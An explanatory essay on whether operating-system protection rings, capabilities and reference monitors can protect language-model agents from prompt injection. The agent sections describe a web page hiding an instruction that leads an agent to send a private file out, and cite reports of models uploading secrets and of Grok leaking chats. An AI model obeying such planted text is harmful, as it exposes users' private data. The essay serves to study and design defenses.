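# Why protection rings may not carry over to language models

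## The comparison between operating systems and language models

An operating system is the software that lets many programs share one computer. Its core, the kernel, runs with full privilege and controls access to memory, files and devices. Other programs run with less privilege because some contain mistakes and some are malicious. The processor keeps track of the difference with protection rings, which are nested privilege levels. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes the most common arrangement, in which the kernel runs in ring 0, the most privileged, and applications run in ring 3, where the processor will not execute certain instructions.

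Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now read email, browse the web and run commands on people's computers. Like operating systems, they handle material from sources that deserve different amounts of trust, and their developers have borrowed the idea of privilege levels to rank those sources. Whether these levels give the same protection as they do in an operating system depends on what does the job of the processor and the kernel in a language model system.

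### Two programs on one machine

Suppose a laptop runs a password manager and a game from an unknown developer, and both programs share the same memory chips and processor. Without protection, the game could read the passwords from memory or overwrite the password manager's code. To prevent this, the processor runs the game in ring 3, where it can reach only the memory that the kernel has assigned to it. To open a file, the game has to make a system call, which hands control to the kernel, and the kernel grants or denies the request. Whatever code the developer writes, the game cannot bypass these checks, because they run in the hardware and the kernel, where the game cannot alter them.

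The separation holds even when programs cooperate. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that chains several programs. Each program keeps its own memory and passes results on through an explicit channel, such as a temporary file. If a privileged program early in the chain reads an administrator's data, the later programs get only what that program passes on.

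### What a language model reads

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. It reads a single sequence of them, the context window, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Prεεmpt* (2025) gives a compact definition. Let V be the set of all tokens, ρ the prompt, and σ the tokens that the model has written so far. The model is a function f that returns a probability distribution over V:

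p = f(ρ, σ)

Software picks one token from p, usually by a random draw, appends it to σ and calls f again, until a special token ends the response. The function f is deterministic, since the same ρ and σ give the same p, but the random draws make the response a random variable.

The model can draw only on this sequence and what training has fixed in its weights. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, point out that the developer's instructions, the user's question, fetched documents and the model's own earlier output arrive as one stream. Providers divide this stream into parts and label each with a role to show where it came from. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds what the person typed, the assistant role holds the model's own output, and the tool role holds material from outside, such as a web page.

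Roles began as a way of phrasing prompts. In 2020 the model GPT-3 might respond to a question with another question, because it was just continuing the text. People therefore wrote "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. GPT-3 had trained on plenty of dialogue, so the most likely continuation was now an answer. In 2022 ChatGPT turned those words into structural markers that the provider's software inserts. If a user types the same characters, the model receives ordinary tokens. Developers later added the tool role to return the results of simple function calls, and it grew into the channel for everything a model takes in from outside. Ye and colleagues call role markers "a formatting trick that became the security architecture" of modern models, in a conclusion that the security technologist Bruce Schneier reprinted in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026).

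### An agent, a web page and a private file

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that fetches a web page or runs a shell command. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its context window and executes its tool calls.

Suppose a user asks an agent on her laptop to summarize a web page. The harness puts a description of the available tools and the user's request into the context window, then runs the model. The model can only output text, so it writes a tool call containing the page's URL. The harness parses the call, fetches the page, appends its contents under the tool role, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The page's author has included an instruction to send a private file from the user's computer to an outside address, perhaps in type too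 small for a person to notice.

What happens next depends on the tokens the model produces. They may form a summary, or they may form a second tool call that reads the private file and sends it off. A harness without further checks will execute that call just as it executed the first, with all the user's access. The second outcome is a successful prompt injection, in which the model follows text from a low-privilege source as an instruction. Ye and colleagues built almost exactly this situation, with a file of secrets and a page to summarize, and found wordings that led models to upload the file. Commercial products have the same weakness. According to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026), researchers got xAI's assistant to leak users' chats.

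The game developer's code runs in its own process, separate from the password manager, but the harness inserts the page author's text into the same sequence as the user's request. Pirch and colleagues looked for an equivalent of process isolation in four agent products and found none. Tools called one after another leave their results in a shared context, where each tool's output can influence the next tool call.

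### An interpreter without a grammar

An interpreter is a program that reads text and carries out what the text describes, as the Python interpreter does with a Python script. A language model loosely fits that description, since it takes in text and produces behavior. Some programming-language researchers take the resemblance literally. *Imprompt* (2026) treats a prompt as a program, with types and function calls, and the model as the engine that executes it. In *PPDL* (2026), a language for chaining model calls and tool calls, a program denotes a probability distribution over possible runs, because the same program can run differently each time.

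Removing this randomness would not make a model secure. Operators can turn off the random draw by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Commercial services still give varying answers at that setting, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause mainly to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Engineers can keep the order of addition constant so that the same input gives the same output, though the software then runs more slowly. But the model could still send the private file, and it would then do so every time it received that input, which could help an attacker.

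The lack of a grammar is harder to repair. Before a Python script runs, Python's rules determine which characters are commands and which are quoted text. *CAI Fluency* (2025) explains that language models learn to approximate such constraints statistically and do not enforce them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the Centre published in December 2025. For decades, attackers have typed database commands into web forms and had the database run them. Programmers can stop this with parameterized queries, which send the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database engine can never read them as a command. A language model that scores CVs for a recruiter has no such separation. If a candidate hides the words "approve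 this CV" in the document, the model receives them in the same form as the recruiter's instructions and computes the next token from both.

The telephone network once had the same defect. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that in the 1960s callers could avoid paying for calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone. John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box produced the tone. AT&T could stop individual tricks by changing the tones or keeping them secret, but some sound would always work because the commands to the switch travelled along the same path as the voices. In the 1980s, a standard called Signaling System 7 fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, so sounds played into a phone could no longer control the switch.

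Schneier doubts that language models can have the same cure, because the mixing is what makes them useful. In the example, a summary has to depend on every sentence of the page, and if the user had asked the agent to install a program by following the page's directions, obeying the page would have been the task. Role markers do amount to a separate channel in one respect, since a web page's author cannot insert a genuine one. But the telephone cure also needed a switch that took no input from the voice channel. Role markers do not supply that, because the model computes its output from the marker and the words together. In 2024 Schneier expected that some researcher would someday separate the two paths. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, still hold that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science".

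### Every instruction in kernel mode

The comparison with operating systems began as a way to organize resources, and early versions barely addressed the security question of who should be kept away from what. In a blog entry, *23rd November 2023*, Willison (2023) noted a talk in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the language model at the center of a new style of operating system, with tools and a file system around it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) credits Ge and colleagues with the first systematic version, in which the model is the kernel, the context window is main memory, external storage is the file system and hardware tools are the peripherals.

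In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that a language model, viewed as an operating system, runs every instruction as though in kernel mode, whoever wrote it. An untrusted third party can therefore in effect run arbitrary code with access to private data. Operating systems had addressed that problem with levels of privilege, and the group proposed the same for models. Their instruction hierarchy ranks roles by whose instructions take priority in a conflict, with the system above the user and the user above anything that comes back from a tool. They trained a model on examples of the behavior they wanted, and it resisted attacks much better than before, although they thought powerful attacks would probably still succeed.

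The instruction hierarchy is less like a protection ring than the shared vocabulary suggests. A program in ring 3 cannot execute a privileged instruction, whatever its purpose. Under the hierarchy, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones and ignore it otherwise. In Wallace and colleagues' example, a chatbot that sells cars should agree to a customer's request to switch to Spanish but refuse a request to sell a car for a dollar. They had a good reason for this condition, since a model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be far less useful. But the model has to interpret and compare the instructions to apply the condition, and an attacker is trying to mislead that same model.

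### Kernel, processor or untrusted user

Later work has kept the analogy but changed the model's place in it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and its context window as the processor, and the agent built around them as the operating system, because agents now do an operating system's work. Agents divide the computer's processes, files and network connections among tasks, route access to those resources through tool calls, and keep notes and settings between sessions. They mostly lack the protection that operating systems developed alongside these functions. By default, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, and Li and colleagues write that there is "no ring 3 for untrusted data".

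Their mapping extends naturally to the protection rings. A processor stores its current privilege level in a register, and that level limits which instructions it will execute. A language model has no such register, so nothing drops to a lower privilege level when the model reads the sentence about the private file in its context window. The tool marker in front of that sentence is one more token in the input.

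Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user, tools to the system calls open to that user, and the harness to the kernel, whereas others compare the model itself to the kernel. Anyone can fall for a phishing email, and a well-built operating system limits the damage when someone does. Pirch and colleagues likewise want an agent's protections to hold even after an attacker has gained complete control of the model's output. They assume this level of control because they see little prospect of making models resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future.

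| Mapping | The language model | The harness | What protects the private file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Operating system that runs everything in kernel mode | No separate part | The model's training to respect the ranking of roles |
| Li and colleagues | Processor | Operating system with most protections missing | Any checks in individual tools, or a sandbox around the whole agent |
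| Pirch and colleagues | Untrusted user | Kernel | Whatever policy the harness enforces on tool calls |

These mappings all describe much the same machinery, so no experiment could show that one is correct and the others false. They matter because they lead to different advice. If the model is the kernel, its judgment is the boundary and no layer beneath it can catch a mistake, so designers can only train it better. This is learned enforcement, in which a rule holds only as far as the model has learned to follow it. If the model is an untrusted program, designers can build rings around it that don't depend on its judgment. This is outside enforcement, in which hardware or ordinary software checks the rule and the model cannot alter the check. *AgentKernel* (2026) takes this approach and wraps the agent in a security kernel that every exchange with models, tools and the outside world must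 pass through. Li and colleagues use a different mapping but also conclude that the check has to be outside the model.

Choosing the second mapping does not settle the question. Suppose the harness forbids the agent to send files. That stops the page's author from getting the file, but it also stops the user from having the agent email the same file to her accountant the next day. Both cases can reach the harness as the same kind of tool call. An operating system could tell the password manager from the game because they were separate programs. The model receives the user's request and the page's text in one context window and produces one stream of output, so a ring around the model encloses both.

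Protection rings guarantee that a check takes place, however cleverly the program being checked is written. How much of that guarantee is lost when enforcement depends on a model's trained judgment? How much can designers recover by moving the check into software that the model cannot alter, and what drawbacks would that have?

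## How protection rings are enforced in hardware

Multics was an operating system that let many people use one large computer at once. Its users wanted to share programs and data but had conflicting interests, so the designers controlled sharing with eight protection rings, numbered 0 to 7. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes how the processor itself could enforce them, and Honeywell built the mechanism into its 6180 computer. Current processors use a simpler scheme, but the Multics design is better to learn from because it also covers a case that today's hardware mostly leaves to software, in which a privileged program uses an address supplied by a less privileged one.

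### Descriptors and brackets

Multics divides memory into segments, each of which holds one program or one collection of data. A program refers to word w of segment s by the pair (s, w), never by a physical address. To find the word, the processor looks up entry s in a table called the descriptor segment. This entry, a segment descriptor, contains the physical address where the segment begins. The processor does this lookup on every memory reference, whether it is fetching an instruction, reading or writing data, or following a pointer (a stored address).

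Since the processor has to read the descriptor anyway, Schroeder and Saltzer could put the access rules there and have the processor check them with very little extra overhead. A descriptor has separate flags that turn reading, writing and executing on or off altogether. It also has three ring numbers, R1 ≤ R2 ≤ R3, which define the ranges of rings, called brackets, in which each kind of access is available if its flag is on.

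| Kind of access | Rings that have it | Example: R1 = 1, R2 = 1, R3 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 0 to R1 | 0 and 1 |
| Read | 0 to R2 | 0 and 1 |
| Execute | R1 to R2 | 1 |
| Call through a gate | R2 + 1 to R3 | 2 to 5 |

The flags and ring numbers come from an access control list, which names the users who may use a segment. When a user's process requests the segment, the supervisor (the Multics term for the kernel) looks up the user on the list and copies the values from the matching entry into the descriptor. A program running in ring n cannot put a ring number below n on any list, so it cannot give a segment more privilege than the program itself has.

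The read and write brackets start at ring 0, because a more privileged ring can read and write whatever a less privileged one can, but the execute bracket starts at R1. If a user's program has R1 = R2 = 5, ring 0 can read the program but cannot run it, so a supervisor procedure that jumps into it by mistake causes an error instead of running the user's code with full privilege. Because R1 is also the top of the write bracket, every ring that can modify a program is at least as privileged as the ring in which the program runs. A language model's context window has no counterpart to this rule, even though it holds web pages alongside the developer's instructions.

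### The comparison on every reference

The processor keeps the current ring in a register, together with the address of the next instruction. Suppose a program in ring 4 executes an instruction that stores a number in a data segment. The processor reads the descriptor of the program's segment and checks that the execute flag is on and that 4 lies between R1 and R2. It then calculates the destination address, reads the descriptor of the data segment, and checks that the write flag is on and that 4 is no greater than that segment's R1. It stores the number only if all these checks pass.

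If any of these comparisons fails, the processor traps. It stops the instruction, switches to ring 0 and jumps to a fixed location in the supervisor. The program cannot prevent this or choose where execution goes next. The supervisor can end the program or deal with the cause and resume the interrupted instruction.

### Gates

A program can move to a higher-numbered ring at any time, since it only loses access by doing so. To move to a lower-numbered ring, it has to call a gate, which is an entry point to the more privileged procedure that outside callers may use. Gates occupy the first words of a segment, and the descriptor records how many there are, so the processor only has to check that the call targets one of those words. The processor then switches to ring R2 of the called segment. Without gates, a caller could skip a procedure's opening checks and jump straight to the instruction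 that uses the extra privilege.

Suppose Alice has sensitive data and wants Bob to use it only through a program that logs each request. She makes the data readable only in rings 0 to 3. She sets the logging program to run in ring 3, with gates open to ring 4, where ordinary Multics programs run. Bob's programs can call the logging program, but the processor traps if they try to read the data directly.

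The Multics developers kept the supervisor in rings 0 and 1 and left the highest-numbered rings for code that users trusted less than their own. For example, a user could run a borrowed program in ring 5. A teacher's grading program in ring 4 could run a student's submission in ring 6, where the submission could not call the supervisor.

Rings protect in one direction only. Alice's program in ring 3 is protected from Bob's programs in ring 4, but it can read and write any data that his programs can. Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledged that rings do not provide for "mutually suspicious programs" within one process. They accepted this limit because the strict ordering made the hardware simple, and a designer could understand the resulting mechanism well enough to be confident that it had no gaps. Capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each carry the right to use one object, do not need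 this ordering.

### The effective ring

A gate controls where a caller enters a privileged procedure, but the caller also passes arguments, which are often addresses. Suppose an accounting procedure in ring 1 writes its result to whatever address the caller supplies. The caller could supply the address of its own billing record, which the procedure is allowed to change but the caller is not. If the processor checked only the current ring, the write would succeed.

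Software can check that a caller has access to the arguments it passes to a more privileged ring, but the check is easy to get wrong. The Honeywell 645, which ran Multics before the 6180, had no ring hardware, so a supervisor routine inspected the arguments of each call into a more privileged ring. It copied the argument list, followed each pointer, and confirmed that the caller had access to the location it pointed to. The called procedure then followed the pointer again to do its work. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) reprint their 1974 report to the US Air Force, in which they explained how to defeat this routine. The 645 allowed a kind of pointer that advanced to the next entry in a table each time the processor used it. An attacker could arrange the table so that the routine reached a location the caller could write, and the privileged procedure then reached one that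 only ring 0 could write.

Van Vleck, in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*, recalls that a bug in argument handling led Schroeder and Saltzer to propose a hardware check. The dates do not fit well, because they presented their design in October 1971 and Van Vleck places the Air Force project in about 1972 to 1974. But the hardware did remove the need for a separate routine. Every pointer carries a ring number, and the processor checks each reference against the effective ring, the highest-numbered ring that could have influenced the address:

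effective ring = max(current ring, ring number on each pointer used, R1 of each segment from which the processor read a pointer)

The formula includes R1 because R1 is the highest-numbered ring that can write to a segment, so code running in that ring could have altered a pointer stored there.

The accounting procedure has the values in the table's last column, R1 = R2 = 1 and R3 = 5. A caller in ring 5 enters the procedure through a gate, and execution moves to ring 1. The caller has passed a pointer to its own billing record. The pointer is marked ring 5, and the record is writable only in rings 0 and 1. When the procedure tries to write through this pointer, the effective ring is max(1, 5) = 5, and the processor traps. The procedure could write to the same record through its own pointer, marked ring 1 and stored where the caller cannot access it, because the effective ring would then be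 1.

A caller in ring 5 gains nothing by marking its pointer ring 0. It has to store the pointer in a segment that it can write from ring 5, so the segment's R1 is at least 5, and so is the effective ring. Pointers in the processor's registers are no easier to forge, because the instructions that load these registers also copy the effective ring into them. The hardware keeps a caller from tricking a privileged procedure, unless that procedure deliberately overwrites a stored pointer's ring number with zero.

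An agent would need something like the effective ring more than the plain comparison, because a tool call carries no record of whose text influenced it. A harness could apply the Multics formula to the context window, but the result would be crude. Any token in the window may influence the next one, so once the model had read the page, all of its output would drop to the page's privilege level, including tool calls the user wanted. The processor can be more exact because it computes an address in a few steps and can track what went into each.

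### What current processors keep

Linux, Windows and macOS use only two privilege levels, although the x86 processors in most laptops and servers offer four. Windows uses two partly because some other processors it once supported had only two. *Flexible Return and Event Delivery (FRED)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a newer x86 mechanism for changing levels that allows moves only between ring 3 and ring 0.

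Page tables now provide most of the protection that segment descriptors once did. A page is a block of memory, usually 4 KB in size. Its entry in the page table contains its physical address and bits that determine whether programs can write to it, execute it, or access it from ring 3. Each process has its own page table, and only the kernel can edit the tables or switch the processor from one to another. On the laptop in the earlier example, the game can't access the password manager's memory because the game's page table has no entry that lets ring 3 code reach it.

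Because execution has its own permission, the kernel can mark memory that holds data as non-executable, and the processor will not run what is stored there. This counters a common attack, the buffer overflow, in which someone sends a program more input than the program has reserved space for. The excess spills into neighboring memory and can overwrite the address to which the program will return next, so that execution jumps into the attacker's input. If that memory is non-executable, the processor traps before running any instruction there. Multics had essentially no buffer overflow problems, and Karger and Schell rank the execute permission first among the hardware features responsible. They also credit the programming language, PL/I, which kept track of the length of text. In 2002 they noted that many operating systems had only recently begun to use the execute permission on x86 processors.

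Non-executable memory separates instructions from data without examining the data, much as parameterized queries do for a database. An attacker can still try to redirect a program to instructions it already contains, but can no longer supply new ones as input.

System calls are the surviving form of gates. The system call instruction switches the processor to ring 0 and jumps to an address the kernel set at startup, so a program can enter the kernel at any time, but only at that address.

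Less of the effective ring survives in current hardware. *CPU Rings, Privilege, and Protection* explains that x86 processors have a version of it for segments. The processor takes the less privileged of the current level and a requested level, and compares it with the level in the segment's descriptor. However, the requested level comes with the address, and a program can set it to anything, so the kernel has to correct it before use. Intel supplied an instruction for this, but its manual page, *ARPL*, lists it as unavailable in 64-bit mode, which nearly all current systems use. A 64-bit kernel instead relies on its own code to test whether an address from a program lies in the program's part of memory. As on the 645, programmers have to remember to make the check and write it correctly.

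### Why the check is hard to get around

According to Karger and Schell, the most outstanding feature of the Multics controls was that they worked by "form" and not by "content". The processor compares a few small numbers in the same way for every program, regardless of the program's purpose or how well its author has disguised it. In the older approach, programmers tried to anticipate every kind of harmful request and write code to catch it, which Karger and Schell called "essentially a battle of wits" between the system's programmers and the attacker.

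The program also cannot change the numbers in the descriptors. Descriptors are stored in memory, but the descriptor segment has its own descriptor, which denies write access. The processor finds the descriptor segment through a register that only ring 0 can load. An attacker would therefore have to get past the check before being able to weaken it. These properties made Multics a promising base for a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access and is small enough to verify.

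These protections depend on privileged software setting the descriptors correctly. *CPU Rings, Privilege, and Protection* attributes the frequent crashes of Windows 95 and 98 to Microsoft's decision to leave important data structures open to ordinary programs for the sake of compatibility. Karger and Schell showed that the privileged software could also be subverted. They planted a trap door, hidden code that an attacker can use later, in the Multics routine that sets ring brackets. Honeywell unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon, and nobody found it until about a year after their report appeared. The trap door was harmless as planted, but changing one instruction would have made it malicious, and the processor would have enforced whatever brackets the altered routine set.

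The hardware itself can have faults. Karger and Schell wrote a program that tested the 645's protection about once a minute, for 1,100 hours spread over a year. No component failed in that time, but the program found that the processor skipped the access check for one unusual arrangement of instructions. Honeywell's engineers had introduced the fault while modifying the machine at MIT, and had then modified the machines at every other site in the same way.

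The developers also weakened the protection to save time. Crossing between rings was slow on the 645, so they moved one routine that ran with the processor's full privileges from ring 0 into the user's ring. They thought this was safe because callers could enter the routine only at its first word. Karger and Schell found that a caller could set a register beforehand to make the routine jump to an instruction of the caller's choice, still with full privileges, and use this to overwrite a descriptor. The 6180 prevented this kind of mistake by ignoring the full-privilege setting outside ring 0.

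### Meltdown

The best-known failure of the privilege boundary in current processors also came from optimizations for speed. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that any program in ring 3 could read the kernel's memory on Intel processors going back to 2010. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero discovered the same flaw independently. The attack required no bug in the operating system and worked on both Linux and Windows.

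Operating systems at the time included the kernel's memory in every process's page table so that the processor could enter the kernel without changing tables. Only a permission bit, which marked this memory as off limits to ring 3, kept programs from accessing it. The kernel's part of the table typically covered all or most of physical memory, including memory that belonged to other programs.

Processors also save time through out-of-order execution. They start on later instructions before earlier ones have finished, and throw away the results if it turns out that those instructions should not have run. On the vulnerable processors, a forbidden read could fetch its data and pass it to the following instructions before the trap took effect. The attack uses that brief interval:

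1. The program reads a byte from a kernel address. The processor will trap, but it has already begun the next instructions with the byte's value, say 84.
2. One of those instructions uses the value to choose among 256 pages of the program's own memory, and reads from page 84. The processor puts a copy of what it read into the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
3. The processor traps and discards the byte, along with everything computed from it. It does not remove the copy from the cache.
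4. The program, which has arranged to survive the trap, measures how long it takes to read from each of the 256 pages. Page 84 is faster than the rest, so the secret byte was 84.

Lipp and colleagues repeated these steps at one address after another and read memory at up to 503 KB per second, with an error rate of about 0.02%. They recovered passwords saved in Firefox and read data across containers, which hosting companies use to separate customers on a shared machine. The attack failed on the AMD and ARM processors they tried, but those processors also kept executing instructions after a forbidden access, and the group thought a faster version might succeed.

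The access rules held throughout. The forbidden byte never ended up in a register or memory location that the program could read, and the trap occurred as it should. But the rules covered only the contents of registers and memory, and the program could learn the secret from how long a read took.

Replacing the hardware would have taken years, so operating system developers changed the page tables instead, using an existing design called kernel page table isolation. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) recounts that the design predates Meltdown and that its inventors meant it to stop a different attack, which revealed where in memory the kernel was. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)*, each process gets two page tables. The processor uses the complete one while it runs the kernel and a reduced one while it runs the program. The reduced table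 maps the program's own memory and the little that the processor needs to enter and leave the kernel. When the program tries to read any other kernel address, the processor finds no physical address for it and so has nothing to fetch.

Lipp and colleagues tested this repair and confirmed that it stopped the leak, except at a few memory locations that x86 processors require in both tables. Those locations hold no passwords or keys, though they may hold pointers that reveal the kernel's position. The kernel's developers also guarded against their own mistakes by marking the program's memory as non-executable in the complete table. If the kernel returns to a program without switching tables, the program crashes at its first instruction instead of running with the kernel's memory exposed. The repair uses an extra 4 KB of memory per process and adds roughly a hundred processor cycles for each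 table switch, which happens on every entry to the kernel and every exit.

Lipp and colleagues considered making future processors finish the permission check before each read, which would slow down all reads. They preferred to reserve the upper half of the address range for the kernel, so that the processor could tell from the address alone that a read was forbidden, before fetching anything.

Both the software repair and the proposed hardware work without recognizing an attack. An attacker could write the Meltdown steps in countless ways, so a filter that searched programs for them would return defenders to the battle of wits with attackers. But every version has to fetch data from a kernel address, so all of them, including those nobody has written yet, fail once the page table no longer maps that data. MIT's repair of the argument-checking routine on the 645 was much narrower. It banned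 the kind of pointer that Karger and Schell had used and, as they pointed out, left the general problem of checking arguments unsolved.

Page table isolation blocks leaks that take this route, but not others. Spectre, a related attack from the same period, gets a victim program to leak data it is allowed to read, so hiding the kernel's memory from the attacker does not prevent it. A year later, *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi et al., 2019) showed that programs in ring 3 could recover data the kernel had just written. The attack used the store buffer, a part of the processor that holds data on its way to memory and that nobody had previously examined for leaks of this kind.

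## Capabilities, the confused deputy and the reference monitor

Meltdown and Fallout exploited faults in particular processors. Even on a processor without such faults, rings protect a program only from less privileged programs. Schroeder and Saltzer accepted this limit for the sake of simplicity.

### Two programs that distrust each other

Schroeder later looked for a way around this limit in *Cooperation of Mutually Suspicious Subsystems in a Computer Utility* (1972). He imagines a consulting firm that has spent heavily on a model of traffic in a large city. The firm wants to sell use of the model without revealing its survey data or algorithms, and it needs reliable usage records for billing. A planning board wants to run the model on possible expressway routes, which it does not want to disclose early. So the board's program has to call the firm's program.

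No choice of rings protects both sides. If the firm's program runs in ring 3 and the board's in ring 4, the firm can read the board's routes. If the rings are swapped, the board can copy the firm's model. If both programs run in the same ring, each side can read the other's data.

A program that calls another usually passes the addresses of its arguments, and the called program needs access to those addresses. If the called program is in a more privileged ring, the nesting of rings already gives it that access. Schroeder proposed that the processor instead grant access to the arguments when the call is made and withdraw it on return. The firm's program would then see the figures that the board passed to it and none of the board's other data. Schroeder did not try to stop the firm's program from remembering those figures and revealing them later. He thought that would probably require inspection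 of the program and legal penalties.

Current operating systems mostly handle mutual distrust by running programs in separate processes, as with the game and the password manager. Code within a single process usually isn't protected from other code in that process, so a program that loads a third-party library gives the library access to all of the program's memory.

### A list of what a program can reach

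Capabilities can give each program exactly the rights it needs, without ranking the programs. *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word to Dennis and Van Horn of MIT, who described a hypothetical operating system in 1966. In their design, each running program has a list of capabilities. Each capability identifies an object, such as a segment of memory or a directory, and specifies what the program may do with it. To use an object, the program gives the capability's position in the list, so it cannot even refer to an object that is not there.

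The owner of a program can let others call it by giving them an entry capability, which permits calls only to certain starting points. The operating system runs the called program with the owner's list of capabilities, plus one that the caller passes as an argument. In Schroeder's example, the planning board would hold an entry capability for the traffic model and pass a capability for the segment that contains its figures. The firm could reach that segment but nothing else belonging to the board, and the board could not reach the model's code or data.

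A capability system grants access to any program that holds the right capability, as a lock opens for anyone with the key, so it doesn't look up names in access control lists as Multics does. This makes access easy to lend but hard to take back. Once programs have copied a capability and passed it on, the object's owner may not know who has it. The owner can cancel the copies only if the designers made them refer to the object through an intermediate record, which the owner can delete.

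### Keeping a capability unforgeable

A capability is stored as bits, and a program that could write those bits could give itself access to anything. Dennis and Van Horn had the operating system manage the lists of capabilities. The first machine to use their design, a PDP-1 at MIT, kept each list in a part of memory that the program could neither examine nor modify.

The CAP computer, which the University of Cambridge built in the 1970s, enforced the separation between capabilities and data in the processor. Needham and Walker (1977) write in *The Cambridge CAP Computer and its protection system* that its aim was to let each module of a program access exactly the data it needs to work correctly. A CAP program refers to a word of memory through a capability. For example, the address 4/3/26 means word 26 of the segment whose capability is in slot 3 of capability segment 4. A capability for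 a segment gives access to it either as data or as a store of capabilities, never both. Ordinary instructions work only on data, so even a program that holds a segment of capabilities has no instruction for writing bits of its choice there.

The REFINE instruction copied a capability and could narrow the access it granted. A program with read and write access to a whole segment could use REFINE to pass on read access to a small part of it. Only a few system procedures were exempt from the restriction on mixing data and capabilities. They could treat the same memory as both, and the protection of the whole machine depended on their being correct.

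CHERI, a later Cambridge project with SRI International, adds capabilities to conventional processors. Watson, Moore and colleagues (2019), in *An Introduction to CHERI*, describe how capabilities can replace pointers in C and C++ programs. A CHERI capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it covers and a set of permissions. Together these take up 128 bits, and the hardware stores one more bit, the tag, separately (*A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, 2026). If a program writes ordinary data over a capability, the processor clears the tag. If the program then tries to use the result as a capability, the processor raises an exception before any memory access, according to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026). An attacker who knew all 128 bits of a valid capability could therefore write them into memory but could not use them to access anything, because the tag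 would not be set.

*Architectural rules for capability use* states two properties that the processor maintains. A program can use a capability only if valid operations derived it from another valid capability. And if a program derives capability c′ from capability c, then

bounds(c′) ⊆ bounds(c) and permissions(c′) ⊆ permissions(c)

When the machine starts, the firmware receives capabilities for the whole address space, and every later capability derives from those. Since each step can only preserve or reduce access, no sequence of instructions lets a program expand its access. Sealed capabilities follow separate rules, and a program cannot use or modify one until an authorized operation unseals it. Programs use them for calls from one protected part to another.

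Arm released a prototype CHERI processor, Morello, in January 2022. CHERI's properties hold on a real chip only if the circuits implement its rules correctly, and Meltdown showed how optimizations can undermine a sound rule. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) therefore applies mathematical proof to the design of a CHERI processor, including its optimizations.

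### The compiler and the billing file

Unforgeable rights do not help if a program can be tricked into using its own rights for someone else. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true story" of how this happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler used a statistics file in the same directory to record which language features people used. Users could not write to SYSX, so the company gave the compiler a permission, the home files license, to write files in its own directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

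The compiler could also write debugging output to any file the user named. One user had learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

The access check worked as designed. It confirmed that the compiler could write to the file, but the relevant permission was the user's. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its license and the user who ran it, and its request did not specify which one it was using.

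Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse the name BILL, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some programs needed more than two, and there were kinds of authority other than file access. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

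In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output instead of a file name. The compiler would use the first to write its statistics and the second to write its debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not pass one to the compiler. This removes the fault because a capability both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it.

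The effective ring on Multics stops a similar trick because each pointer carries a ring number. Hardy's compiler received a file name, which is text with no record of who supplied it.

An agent that reads web pages is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the user's authority, and the file path in a tool call may have come from the user or from the page. Capabilities would limit the damage, since an agent without a capability for the private file could not send it anywhere. But if the user's task requires that file, the agent must hold the capability while it reads the page. The compiler can be trusted with two capabilities because one fixed piece of its code writes statistics and another writes debugging output. A language model has no such division, so later agent systems built on capabilities have to add one outside the model.

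Hardy had a stake in the remedy, because his company, Key Logic, had developed a capability system called KeyKOS. He reports that his team expected capabilities to take up most of the storage, but that their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms ended up with the disadvantages of both.

### What a reference monitor has to satisfy

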